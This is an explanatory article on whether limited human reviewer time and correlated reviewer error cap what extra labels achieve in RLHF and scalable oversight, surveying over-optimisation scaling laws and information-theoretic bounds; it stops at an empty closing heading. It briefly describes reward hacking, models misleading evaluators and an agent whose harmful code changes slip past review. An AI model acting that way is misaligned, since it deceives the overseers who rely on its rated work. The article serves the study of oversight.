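# Does Human Feedback Capacity Limit What More Labelled Data Can Do in RLHF and Scalable Oversight?

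## Human feedback, reviewer time and what can run out

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, especially language models, on people's judgements of what the models produce. Developers ask people which of two answers is better, train a second model to predict those choices, and use its predictions as the training signal in place of a written rule for what makes a good answer. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) called RLHF the primary strategy for fine-tuning large language models before release.

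RLHF depends on human attention. Almost any careful adult can say which of two travel itineraries reads better, but far fewer people can judge which of two proofs is sound or whether a change to a large program is safe, and each of those judgements may take hours. A developer can get more labels (recorded judgements of a model's output) by asking people to work faster or by having another model produce them. Finding more people who can judge the hard cases is much slower. So it matters whether more labels keep improving the training and checking of AI systems while the number of qualified reviewers stays the same.

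### How RLHF works

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the procedure to one narrow task, summarising Reddit posts. They sampled several summaries of each post, some from the model in training and some from other sources, and paid labellers to pick the better summary in each pair. They fitted a reward model to these choices and trained the summarising model against it. They could then collect new comparisons and repeat the process. Their published dataset holds 64,832 comparisons.

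To turn choices into scores, developers commonly assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Every response has a hidden score, and the chance that a person prefers one response depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y_a \text{ preferred to } y_b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_a) - r(x,y_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

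Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_a$ and $y_b$ are the two responses, $r$ is the hidden score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a 50% chance and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

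where $D$ is the set of labelled comparisons, $y_w$ is the response the person chose, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. If the reward model puts a pair two points apart in the order the labeller chose, that pair adds about 0.13 to the loss before averaging. In the opposite order it adds about 2.13.

A comparison records which response won but not by how much. In an example from Casper and colleagues, evaluators always score type A answers at 1. They score type B answers at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook their merit and score them at 0 in the other 60%. B's average score is 4, yet A wins most comparisons. Collecting more comparisons from the same evaluators would only make the wrong ranking more certain.

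The last step trains the policy, meaning the model itself seen as a rule for choosing responses:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ stands for the probabilities the policy gives to the possible responses to $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this step. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

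Stiennon and colleagues write that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single style of answer and keeps its output close to the kind the reward model saw in training. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, express the same trade-off as a divergence budget $K$, a hard cap on the average divergence, and relate the achievable gain to both $K$ and the number of comparisons. Past some point, the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, which is called over-optimisation.

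Labels also become less useful as the model changes. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that the best comparisons are "on-policy", meaning that they judge responses from the model being trained or a closely related one, because each family of models has its own patterns of phrasing and error. Meta, for instance, collected data for Llama 2 in 14 rounds. A developer with a large archive of old comparisons therefore still needs reviewers to judge the current model's responses.

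### Four quantities behind "more feedback"

People who call for more feedback may mean more labels, more accurate labels, more reviewer hours, or more output waiting to be judged. These can change independently, and much confusion comes from mistaking a change in one for a change in another.

The number of labels is the easiest quantity to raise, and raising it need not involve people. Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons, all supplied by a large reward model standing in for human judgement. The experiment gives some evidence of how training responds to labels, but it doesn't show what it would have taken to get 300,000 sound judgements from people.

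Accuracy is harder to measure because for many tasks nobody knows the right answer, so researchers usually report agreement instead. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers closely and found that the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. High agreement is reassuring, but reviewers may all be making the same mistake. Having several reviewers judge each item can average out independent mistakes but not shared ones, and it takes several times as many hours.

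Reviewer capacity means hours of careful judgement from people able to assess the output. Hiring a thousand more crowdworkers adds no capacity for checking proofs if none of them can understand a proof. The market reflects this to some extent. Lambert describes data vendors as limited by their ability to organise people, and says buyers must book high-demand work, such as mathematics and coding, weeks ahead. He puts a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000.

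How much output needs judging depends on what the labels are for. In training, the developer decides how many responses to send for comparison. When a company checks a deployed system's work, the volume depends on how much people use the system, which reviewers can't control.

### Outputs, review time and hours

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives a compact condition that links three of these quantities:

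$$V \times L \le C$$

$V$ is the number of outputs that need review in a period, $L$ is the reviewer time each one needs at the required depth, and $C$ is the reviewer time available in that period. If $VL$ is greater than $C$, reviewers have to skip some outputs or review every output less thoroughly.

If 20 reviewers can each give 25 hours of careful work a week, they have 500 hours in total. They could spend all of it on 2,000 labels at fifteen minutes each or on 250 labels at two hours each. So when a team reports going from 250 labels a week to 2,000, readers can't tell from those figures alone whether it has expanded its oversight eightfold or cut the time per judgement to an eighth.

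Now suppose the same team must check 10,000 outputs a week, each needing fifteen minutes. The load is 2,500 hours, and the coverage ratio $C/(VL)$ is 0.2, so the team can review one output in five. If 5% of outputs contain an error and a proper review catches 80% of the errors it covers, the team catches 80 of the 500 errors and misses 420. If the volume doubles with the same staff, there are 1,000 errors, and the team still catches 80 but misses 920. The numbers are invented, but the structure is Naito's. A manager who watches only the number of caught errors would see no sign of trouble.

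Naito also calculates that if load grows 30% a year and capacity is otherwise flat, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by 2.6 years. Cutting the growth rate delays it far longer.

Naito wrote about patent examination, litigation and peer review, where anyone may submit, and calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis. He excludes cases where the institution controls its own intake, as a developer does when choosing comparisons for an RLHF training run. For training labels, the inequality is therefore best read as a budget constraint. The account of runaway growth fits the checking of deployed systems better. The condition does not determine how useful the next label would be in either case, because a team could be far short of labelling everything and still gain almost nothing from labelling more.

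### Scalable oversight

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "scalable oversight" for this family of problems. It refers to getting safe behaviour when the designer knows the right objective, or at least has some way of evaluating it, but cannot practically do so often. For an office-cleaning robot, the paper's example, the real objective might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so training relies on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether dirt is visible. A robot could do well on these signals without meeting the real objective by sweeping the mess under the rug.

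"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests making good use of a "limited oversight budget" by combining rare thorough checks with frequent simpler ones. In the formal version, semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the system sees its true reward on only a small fraction of episodes but is evaluated on all of them. It has to learn which simpler signals predict the result of a thorough check, and under what conditions they stop doing so.

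*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills the task requires. This shifts the emphasis from cost, the concern in the 2016 definition, to human ability. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both the expense of frequent human evaluation and the inherent difficulty of judging complex behaviour. More reviewer hours help with the first problem but may do little for the second.

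In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that limited human labour is a more central problem than limited human understanding. He thinks the usual case will be an AI taking a great many actions, any one of which a person could eventually understand after enough investigation, rather than the very powerful AI people tend to picture, whose actions have properties no human could grasp. Developers must therefore decide how much human labour to devote to each action, and it will be far less than the whole project has available. He expects much of the risk to come from early transformative systems that are not much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that the entire project would miss a dangerous action by such a system if everyone examined it, but very plausible that the action would be missed with the labour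 developers actually devote to each one. On this view, a good oversight method produces better judgements from the same amount of human time.

He grants that the distinction disappears for arbitrarily subtle actions, since a check that would exceed the whole budget is no more use than one that would fail however much was spent. A commenter also asked what it would mean to understand one left turn by a maze-solving AI apart from its plan for the maze. The reply gave the example of a coding agent that submits a change to a program. To rate the change and decide whether it is harmful, reviewers have to read parts of the surrounding code, the tests and perhaps the record of the agent's work. Shlegeris added that they need to know how good the proposed answer is, not what the best answer would have been. That seems right, but it also means that $L$ grows with the context a reviewer must absorb,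 so it is not a fixed property of an action.

Some older evidence counts against the assumption that time is enough. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which evaluators of machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time. This does not refute Shlegeris, because giving one evaluator unlimited time is not the same as using a project's full resources. It does show that reviewer time is useful only if the reviewers are able to find the errors.

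His argument suggests that if larger models learn more from each example, developers might do best to buy "many fewer and much more expensive labels" than they do now. In the example above, that means choosing the 250 two-hour verdicts over the 2,000 quick ones. He treats the tradeoff between label quality and quantity as an open question.

He also separates throughput from latency. Throughput is too low when a fixed budget cannot produce enough labels of the required quality. Latency is too high when labels arrive too late to be useful, either because an agent sits idle while somebody reviews a potentially catastrophic action or because the policy has changed since the reviewer saw it. Adding reviewers raises throughput, but it does not cut a two-hour review to ten minutes unless the work can be split. The vendors that Lambert describes deliver comparisons in weekly batches, which may be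 fine for a training run planned around them but is useless for approving an action an agent is waiting to take.

### Competing answers

Some researchers argue that the supply of human judgement limits what more labels can do. Casper and colleagues' survey gives the fullest list of reasons. It divides the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better methods could address within RLHF, and fundamental ones, which could be fully solved only by a method that is no longer RLHF. Its headings list 13 tractable problems and 10 fundamental ones.

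| Stage | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 6, including careless mistakes, biased or malicious evaluators, and evaluators who see only part of the situation | 4: people judge hard tasks badly; models can mislead them; cost trades against quality; richness of feedback trades against efficiency |
| Reward model | 1: evaluating it is difficult and expensive | 4, including the use of one reward function for a diverse society, and reward hacking |
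| Policy | 4, including loss of variety in responses | 2: bad behaviour in deployment despite correct rewards; power-seeking |
| Joint training of both | 2, including errors that build up as the policy shapes its own data | none |

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the reward model. Casper and colleagues divide the problems with RLHF into tractable and fundamental ones, though they call the distinction soft. The shortage of reviewer hours leads to both kinds. Mistakes from haste or inattention count as tractable, while the need to trade cost against quality counts as fundamental because budgets are always finite. Six of their ten fundamental problems arise after the human feedback has been collected, so their analysis supports the view that human judgement is *a* limit more clearly than the view that it is the binding one.

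Rodriguez Dominguez (2026) argues for the stronger view in a single-author preprint, *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*. He argues that if a model learns about the true target only through human signals, and those signals lose information, then some error remains however much data and computing power the developer adds. The theorem assumes that the model that best fits the human signals falls short of the best achievable one, so the result's practical importance depends on how often that is true and how large the shortfall is.

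A second camp holds that model-generated labels can make a limited supply of human feedback go further. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), which trained a model to be less harmful using AI feedback, uses the phrase "scaling supervision" for techniques in which AI helps people supervise AI more efficiently. The long-term aim is to make human supervision "as efficacious as possible", not to remove it. On this account, RLHF is already a step in that direction, since a reward model rather than a person supplies the signal that trains the policy. Methods in which models criticise answers or debate each other before a human judge have the same aim. According to Lambert, many teams new to RLHF skip human data and use AI feedback, though the mix behind the latest leading models is not public. Rodriguez Dominguez accepts that model labels can reduce noise but denies that they add fundamentally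 new information about the target, as outside checks such as running a program can.

Other researchers place the bottleneck elsewhere in the process. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a ByteDance study, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) name reward hacking and falling variety of responses as the main bottlenecks. They added five million training prompts to an initial one million and saw no gain, then got better results by selecting harder prompts and training on coding and mathematics first. The extra prompts required no extra human labels, because a reward model can score the responses. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) suggest that weak returns to extra computation might come from inaccurate reward models or from the way developers optimise the policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward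 Model a Good Teacher?* that even with an accurate reward model, training suffers if the scores barely differ across the responses the policy produces.

These answers overlap more than their wording suggests. For instance, a reward model might be inaccurate because of a poor training method or because there were too few careful labels, and the first camp would say the second case supports its answer.

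Different kinds of evidence measure different things. Mathematical results give the most that labels could achieve under stated assumptions, but don't show whether real reviewers meet those assumptions. Training experiments show how a model's quality changes as the number of labels increases, but they often use a large reward model in place of people, so they don't measure human time or error. Experiments with human judges measure accuracy and minutes per verdict, usually on tasks where the experimenters already know the answer. Records from working systems show real volumes, delays and staffing, but seldom whether a given verdict was correct.

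## Mathematical limits on learning from more human labels

Some mathematical results imply that more labels always help, but that each further improvement requires many times as many labels as the last. Others imply that some error will remain no matter how many labels are collected. Which limit applies to a project depends largely on whether its reviewers make mistakes independently of one another.

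### Over-optimisation

Measuring how true quality rises and then falls under over-optimisation takes more human judgements than most teams can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a model in place of human labellers. This "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on such labels, optimised against the proxies, and used the gold model to track "true" quality.

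They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the system draws $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

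The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon it starts to fall. Both have different values for the two methods. Suppose, using invented numbers, that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-$n$. The gain peaks at 1 when the divergence is 4, then falls to 0.75 at a divergence of 9 and to zero at 16. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula after looking at results for $n$ up to 1,000, then tested it successfully at 60,000.

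Gao and colleagues explain the curve through Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Ordinary noise explains part of the effect. If the proxy score is true quality plus a random error, then choosing high scorers partly means choosing errors that happen to be positive. When quality and error vary equally, each extra point of proxy score reflects, on average, only half a point of true quality. But if both follow normal distributions, true quality still rises with the proxy score, so such noise can't produce the fall.

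The researchers attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps, and harder optimisation will produce more of these overlong answers. They had seen this with answer length in other experiments.

With the proxy held at 12 million parameters, more labels gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons were no better than one, but a single pass over four times as many comparisons did substantially better, so the benefit came from new labels rather than longer training. The researchers found a clean rule for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ change with the size of the proxy, but could not find one for the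 size of the dataset.

Gao and colleagues also calculated what developers might gain by collecting labels in rounds and training a new reward model each time. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances $d$ add up across rounds, splitting the training into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. Keeping the coefficients constant presumably requires a fresh dataset of similar size in every round, so the number of labels would grow in proportion to $k$, but the benefit would grow only with $\log k$. They had not tested this, and they expected the formula to fail once the rounds became very short.

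All these results concern models of the GPT-3 generation, and all treat the gold model's labels as correct. Gao and colleagues call this assumption their main limitation. A human labeller may choose a response that only appears to do what was wanted, and these experiments exclude that kind of error.

### A bound that grows with the logarithm of the data

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues gave a rule for dataset size. Their theorem uses a simplified model with many possible responses, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is an admissible answer to a given prompt with probability $p$, so $p$ reflects how much labels collected for one prompt help with another. A labeller compares $M$ pairs of responses without knowing which prompt will come up.

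The base policy picks admissible responses without any knowledge of their rewards, and therefore earns $\mu$ on average. The trained policy may use the comparisons in any way it likes, provided its average divergence from the base policy stays within the budget $K$. Its gain over $\mu$, written $\Delta$, satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The logarithm is natural, and $K$ is in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms (one bit is about 0.69 nats). The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, and the bound from each term has its own short proof.

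For the divergence term, the proof starts from the base policy, which chooses responses independently of reward, so its reward is a draw from the normal distribution. A policy can beat that distribution's mean only by shifting probability towards better responses, which increases its divergence from the base policy. A standard inequality from information theory bounds the gain by $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. The bound is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Roughly speaking, a divergence of $K$ nats allows a policy to pick the best of $e^K$ candidates, and the best of $N$ normal draws tends to lie about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean.

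The data term comes from counting the responses that the labels cover. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. The labels give no information about the rest, so their expected reward is still $\mu$. Of the compared responses, about $2pM$ will be admissible for a given prompt, and the policy can do no better than pick the best of those. The maximum of that many normal draws again grows with the square root of a logarithm. The 1 inside the logarithm allows for falling back on an average response when none of the compared ones is any good. This argument holds for any method of fitting the reward model, even if every label is correct.

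Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can get close to the bound. The developer picks about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compares every pair once. A budget of 10,000 comparisons allows 141 responses, whose 9,870 pairwise comparisons reveal their full ranking. The policy then chooses the highest-ranked admissible response that its divergence budget allows. When both budgets are large, the guaranteed gain and the upper bound differ by a factor of at most $\sqrt{2}$. If the labels are noisy, the developer ranks responses by the share of comparisons they win, and with enough comparisons the independent errors average out.

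The returns diminish steeply. Increasing the number of comparisons a hundredfold, from 10,000 to 1,000,000, raises the leading term $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about 22%, from 3.03 to 3.72. Raising it another 22% would take a billion comparisons, and doubling its value at 10,000 would take $10^{16}$.

These percentages ignore $p$, which can have a large effect. If only one response in a hundred is admissible for a typical prompt, the full data bound is $3.26\sigma$ at 10,000 comparisons and $4.45\sigma$ at a million, 37% higher. Extra labels help more when each prompt can use only a few of them, but the growth is still eventually logarithmic.

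Aouad and colleagues conclude from the bound that the divergence budget should grow in step with $\log(pM)$. If it grows more slowly, the developer pays for labels that the policy can't use. If it grows faster, the developer risks over-optimisation. Suppose $p$ stays at 0.01 and a team uses best-of-1,000 sampling, which has a divergence of about 6 nats and so caps the gain at $3.46\sigma$. With 10,000 comparisons, the data are the tighter limit and cap the gain at $3.26\sigma$. Increasing the dataset to a million comparisons raises the cap only to $3.46\sigma$, because the divergence budget is now the tighter limit. To benefit fully from the larger dataset, the team would have to sample about 54,000 responses per prompt. If quality levelled off in such a project, the team might blame the labels when the cause was a fixed divergence budget.

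The theorem explains levelling off better than decline. In the proof that the bound is nearly attainable, the reward model's score for each response is the best possible estimate of its true reward given the labels. Optimising a policy against this score never lowers its expected true reward, however large the budget. The falling part of Gao and colleagues' curves must therefore come from how real reward models differ from this ideal.

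A more serious objection is that the theorem assumes rewards are independent. Under this assumption, a label on one response gives no information about responses outside the comparisons. Real reward models are useful because they generalise. From a few thousand examples, a reward model may learn that answers which ignore the question are bad, and apply this to answers nobody has labelled. If true reward depended on a handful of recognisable features, a modest number of comparisons could reveal almost all of it, and the data bound wouldn't hold. The theorem therefore can't establish, without experiments, that real training follows the same slow curve.

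### The bound in experiments

Aouad and colleagues ran an experiment similar to Gao and colleagues' with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each dataset size, they recorded the highest average gold score the proxy reached through best-of-$N$ selection, for $N$ up to 8,192. They also tried exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled responses to imitate an ideal form of reinforcement learning.

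They then asked which curve best fit the results. The table gives $R^2$, the share of variation each curve accounts for, for four of their ten settings.

| Proxy size | Labels | Selection method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | exact | best-of-$N$ | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | best-of-$N$ | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
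| 1.7 billion | noisy | best-of-$N$ | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | exact | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Growth in proportion to $M$, or even to $\sqrt{M}$, fits badly in every case, which is good evidence that returns diminish quickly, including for reward models that generalise to prompts outside their training data. The evidence for the exact form of the curve is weaker. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fits about as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$, and slightly better when the labels are noisy. For the two larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fits better by a statistically significant margin when the labels are exact. If $\log M$ were the right curve, going from 10,000 to a million comparisons would raise the leading term by 50%, rather than the 22% implied by $\sqrt{\log M}$.

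The experiment also did not measure the 22% figure. Each fitted curve has the form $a + b f(M)$, where $a$ can take any value, so the percentage gain between two dataset sizes depends on $a$ as well as on the shape of the curve.

Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. A team that labels one pair for each of 300,000 prompts would have a dataset as large as the largest one but far more varied, and might see a different curve. They also used the gold scores to find each peak. A developer without gold scores would have to guess when to stop, and would usually do somewhat worse.

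Aouad and colleagues used no human labels, and they left tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work. They tested the effect of noise by drawing each label at random from the Bradley-Terry model, so labels were often wrong when the two options were nearly tied. In the largest dataset, 33.6% of the labels differed from the exact ones. The slow curve still fit the results, though slightly less closely.

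It's reassuring that training could tolerate a third of its labels being flipped at random. But the errors were independent of one another given the gold scores, so they tended to cancel. If human reviewers share a weakness for confident prose, their mistakes will favour it across thousands of comparisons. The experiment doesn't show how training would handle such shared errors.

### When reviewers make the same mistake

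The effect of shared error is easiest to see when several reviewers score the same output and the developer averages their scores. Let $\sigma^2$ now stand for the variance of one reviewer's error, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two reviewers' errors. Adding up $n$ errors gives $n$ variance terms of $\sigma^2$ each and $n(n-1)$ covariance terms of $\rho\sigma^2$ each. Averaging divides the total by $n^2$, so the variance of the averaged error is

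$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right]$$

If the errors in $n$ labels each have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the error in their average has variance $\rho\sigma^2 + (1-\rho)\sigma^2/n$. The second term shrinks as the developer adds reviewers, but the first doesn't change. The average of $n$ independent labels would have an error variance of $\sigma^2/n$, so the correlated labels are worth $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones.

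| Correlation between errors | 3 labels are worth | 10 labels | 100 labels | Unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

If reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.3, ten labels are as informative as 2.7 independent ones, and no number of labels is as informative as more than 3.3. If each reviewer's score on a ten-point scale is typically off by 2 points, averaging the scores of ten independent reviewers reduces the typical error to 0.6. With a correlation of 0.3, ten reviewers reduce it only to 1.2, and an unlimited number would still leave it at 1.1. If each judgement takes two hours, going from three reviewers to ten adds fourteen hours of work per output but less information than one more independent reviewer would provide.

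Statisticians and decision analysts have known for decades that adding sources of information helps less when their errors are correlated. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each further source can drop very rapidly. Their analysis covered sources of estimates in general, so it applies to model judges with overlapping errors as well as to human labellers.

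A developer may therefore gain more from changing who reviews than from adding more of the same people. Lowering the correlation $\rho$ from 0.3 to 0.1 raises a panel's maximum value from 3.3 independent labels to 10. A developer who has the right answers for some outputs can also measure a shared bias and correct for it. The formula assumes that all reviewers are equally accurate and equally correlated, which real panels won't be, and it doesn't give the value of $\rho$ for any particular task.

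Shared error can reduce the gain from training even when labels are unlimited. Suppose reviewers' common tastes add a fixed amount to the apparent quality of each response, and these amounts are normally distributed across responses and unrelated to true quality. With unlimited labels, the developer learns the sum of true quality and shared error exactly, but cannot separate the two. If the shared error has half the variance of true quality, Gao and colleagues' formula for noise implies that two thirds of the apparent gain is real. Choosing the response with the highest apparent quality then yields about 82% of the gain that unbiased labels would give, regardless of the number of responses.

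With more labels from the same reviewers, the error in judging a single output stops falling at a fixed level, while the gain from training keeps growing slowly, reduced by a constant fraction. This is a milder limit than the word "bottleneck" might suggest, but it depends on the shared error being unrelated to quality and rarely extreme. Strong optimisation favours the highest-scoring responses, which may include some that every reviewer badly overrates. True quality can then fall, as in Gao and colleagues' curves, and more labels from the same reviewers would not correct the problem because they would repeat the same error.

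### A capacity bound and repeated questions

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, makes the stronger claim that labels alone cannot push error below a certain floor. The paper models human feedback as a two-stage channel. A person starts with a target $U$, which is what they actually want, then forms a simplified internal judgement $H$ of that target and expresses the judgement as feedback $Y$. The learner receives $Y$ and some public context, but not $H$.

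Each stage can lose information. Cao measures how much gets through using mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. $Y$ can carry no more information about $U$ than passes through the narrower stage. Cao calls this limit the capacity, $C$, and suspects that the judgement stage is often the narrower one.

To get a floor on error, Cao imagines $T$ possible targets, all equally likely and different enough that acting on the wrong one costs something. Fano's inequality, a classical result in information theory, says how often anyone must misidentify the target when they have too little information. If a correct identification costs nothing and a wrong one costs 1, the average loss satisfies

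$$\text{loss} \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{C + \log 2}{\log T}$$

With 1,024 possible targets, a learner needs 10 bits to identify one. If the feedback carries 4 bits, the learner's error rate is at least $1 - (4+1)/10 = 0.5$, where the added 1 is $\log 2$ in bits. The same formula gives the capacity needed for a chosen error rate. An error rate of 10% requires at least 8 bits with 1,024 targets and at least 17 bits with about a million.

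The number of labels doesn't appear in this formula, and Cao concludes that adding labels cannot lower the floor when the capacity and the set of targets are fixed. But the number is absent because of how Cao sets up the problem. The learner acts on a single feedback signal $Y$ for each target. When the paper later considers a dataset of many labels, each label has its own target, so a label for one target doesn't help to identify another.

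Asking about the same target more than once can lower the learner's error rate. Suppose a reviewer names the right target half the time and otherwise names one of the other 1,023 at random. One answer carries almost exactly 4 bits, and acting on it gives an error rate of 0.5, right at the floor. If the learner collects ten answers with independent errors, the right target has a 98.9% chance of appearing at least twice, while wrong answers rarely repeat. Choosing the most frequent answer is then wrong about 1% of the time.

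The inequality gives the same result once it counts all the answers. Two independent answers can carry up to 8 bits, which lowers the floor to 0.1, and with three answers the floor disappears. The inequality would hold if $C$ included everything reviewers ever convey about a target, as someone defending Cao might argue, but then extra labels would raise $C$, and it would no longer follow that they can't help.

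In RLHF, many labels do share a target. Thousands of comparisons may all reflect the same preference for accurate, readable answers. So Cao's theorem, as stated, doesn't show that RLHF has a floor that more labels can't get below.

One version of the argument still holds. Suppose a reviewer has misread what the task requires. Asking them ten times yields ten reports of the same mistaken judgement $H$, and no number of reports can give the learner more information about $U$ than $H$ contains. The same limit applies to ten reviewers who have all misread the task in the same way, which is the shared-error problem in information-theoretic terms. Collecting more labels overcomes a bottleneck in expressing judgements, but not one in forming them, unless new reviewers form their judgements independently.

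Cao's setting also fits some checking of deployed systems. Each code change that an AI submits is a new question, and if reviewers have time for only one verdict on each, their verdicts on earlier changes may help little in judging the current one. More information per verdict would help, and a longer review might provide it.

Besides the floor, Cao gives an upper limit on error, using PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error on new cases by the error on the training data plus a penalty for how much the model has adapted to that data. Capacity limits the penalty. But in the 4-bit example, putting the capacity limit into the formula gives a penalty of at least 1.18, when the worst possible loss is 1. The upper limit is therefore uninformative, and more labels wouldn't change that, because the formula again gives each label its own target.

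Cao does not measure the capacity of real reviewers, but lists doing so as a priority for future work. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher, and its only posted version is dated 19 September 2025. Gao and colleagues, by comparison, published their study at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023. Fano's inequality is standard, so the weaker part of Cao's claim is the step from one signal per target to "adding labels".

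### Slow growth and true ceilings

More labels cannot eliminate error when two different targets would produce the same labels. *NL-PAC* (2026), a paper on supervision that passes through a language model, states this condition precisely. If two possible targets disagree on a share $D$ of cases, and the labels on those cases look the same whichever target is right, then no learning rule can have an error rate below $D/2$ on both targets, however large the sample. This bound is tight, because choosing between the two targets by a coin toss achieves exactly $D/2$ on average.

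Suppose 10% of an AI's code changes contain a flaw that reviewers can't detect in the time they have. The reviewers approve these changes whether the learning target counts them as unacceptable or fine, so a learner that relies only on their labels can't guarantee an error rate below 5%, however many labels it has. The same problem arises in the earlier example from Casper and colleagues, in which evaluators record which answer won but not by how much, so very different sets of true scores lead to identical comparisons.

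Aouad and colleagues' simplified model has no such pair of targets, as long as the developer can keep comparing new responses. Each new comparison shifts the odds a little, and progress is slow because good responses are rare. In this model, more labels and a larger divergence budget together always bring some improvement, though the amounts needed soon become absurdly large.

Developers may find the two situations hard to distinguish using a learning curve. On the $\sqrt{\log M}$ rule, going from one million comparisons to two million raises the leading term by 2.5%. Developers could easily miss that increase in a typical experiment, so a curve that looks flat may still be rising. They can just as easily make the opposite mistake if they measure progress with held-out labels from the same reviewers. Those labels contain the same shared errors as the training data, so the score can keep improving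 long after true accuracy has stopped improving.

To tell them apart, the team needs some outputs whose true quality it knows from another source, such as a much longer examination or a test of whether the program works. If the gap between the reviewers' verdicts and the truth on those outputs stays the same as labels accumulate, more labels of the same kind won't close it. The team would then need to give reviewers more time for each verdict, find reviewers who make different mistakes, or obtain evidence that doesn't depend on reviewers.

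## How far a model judge can stretch a fixed set of human labels

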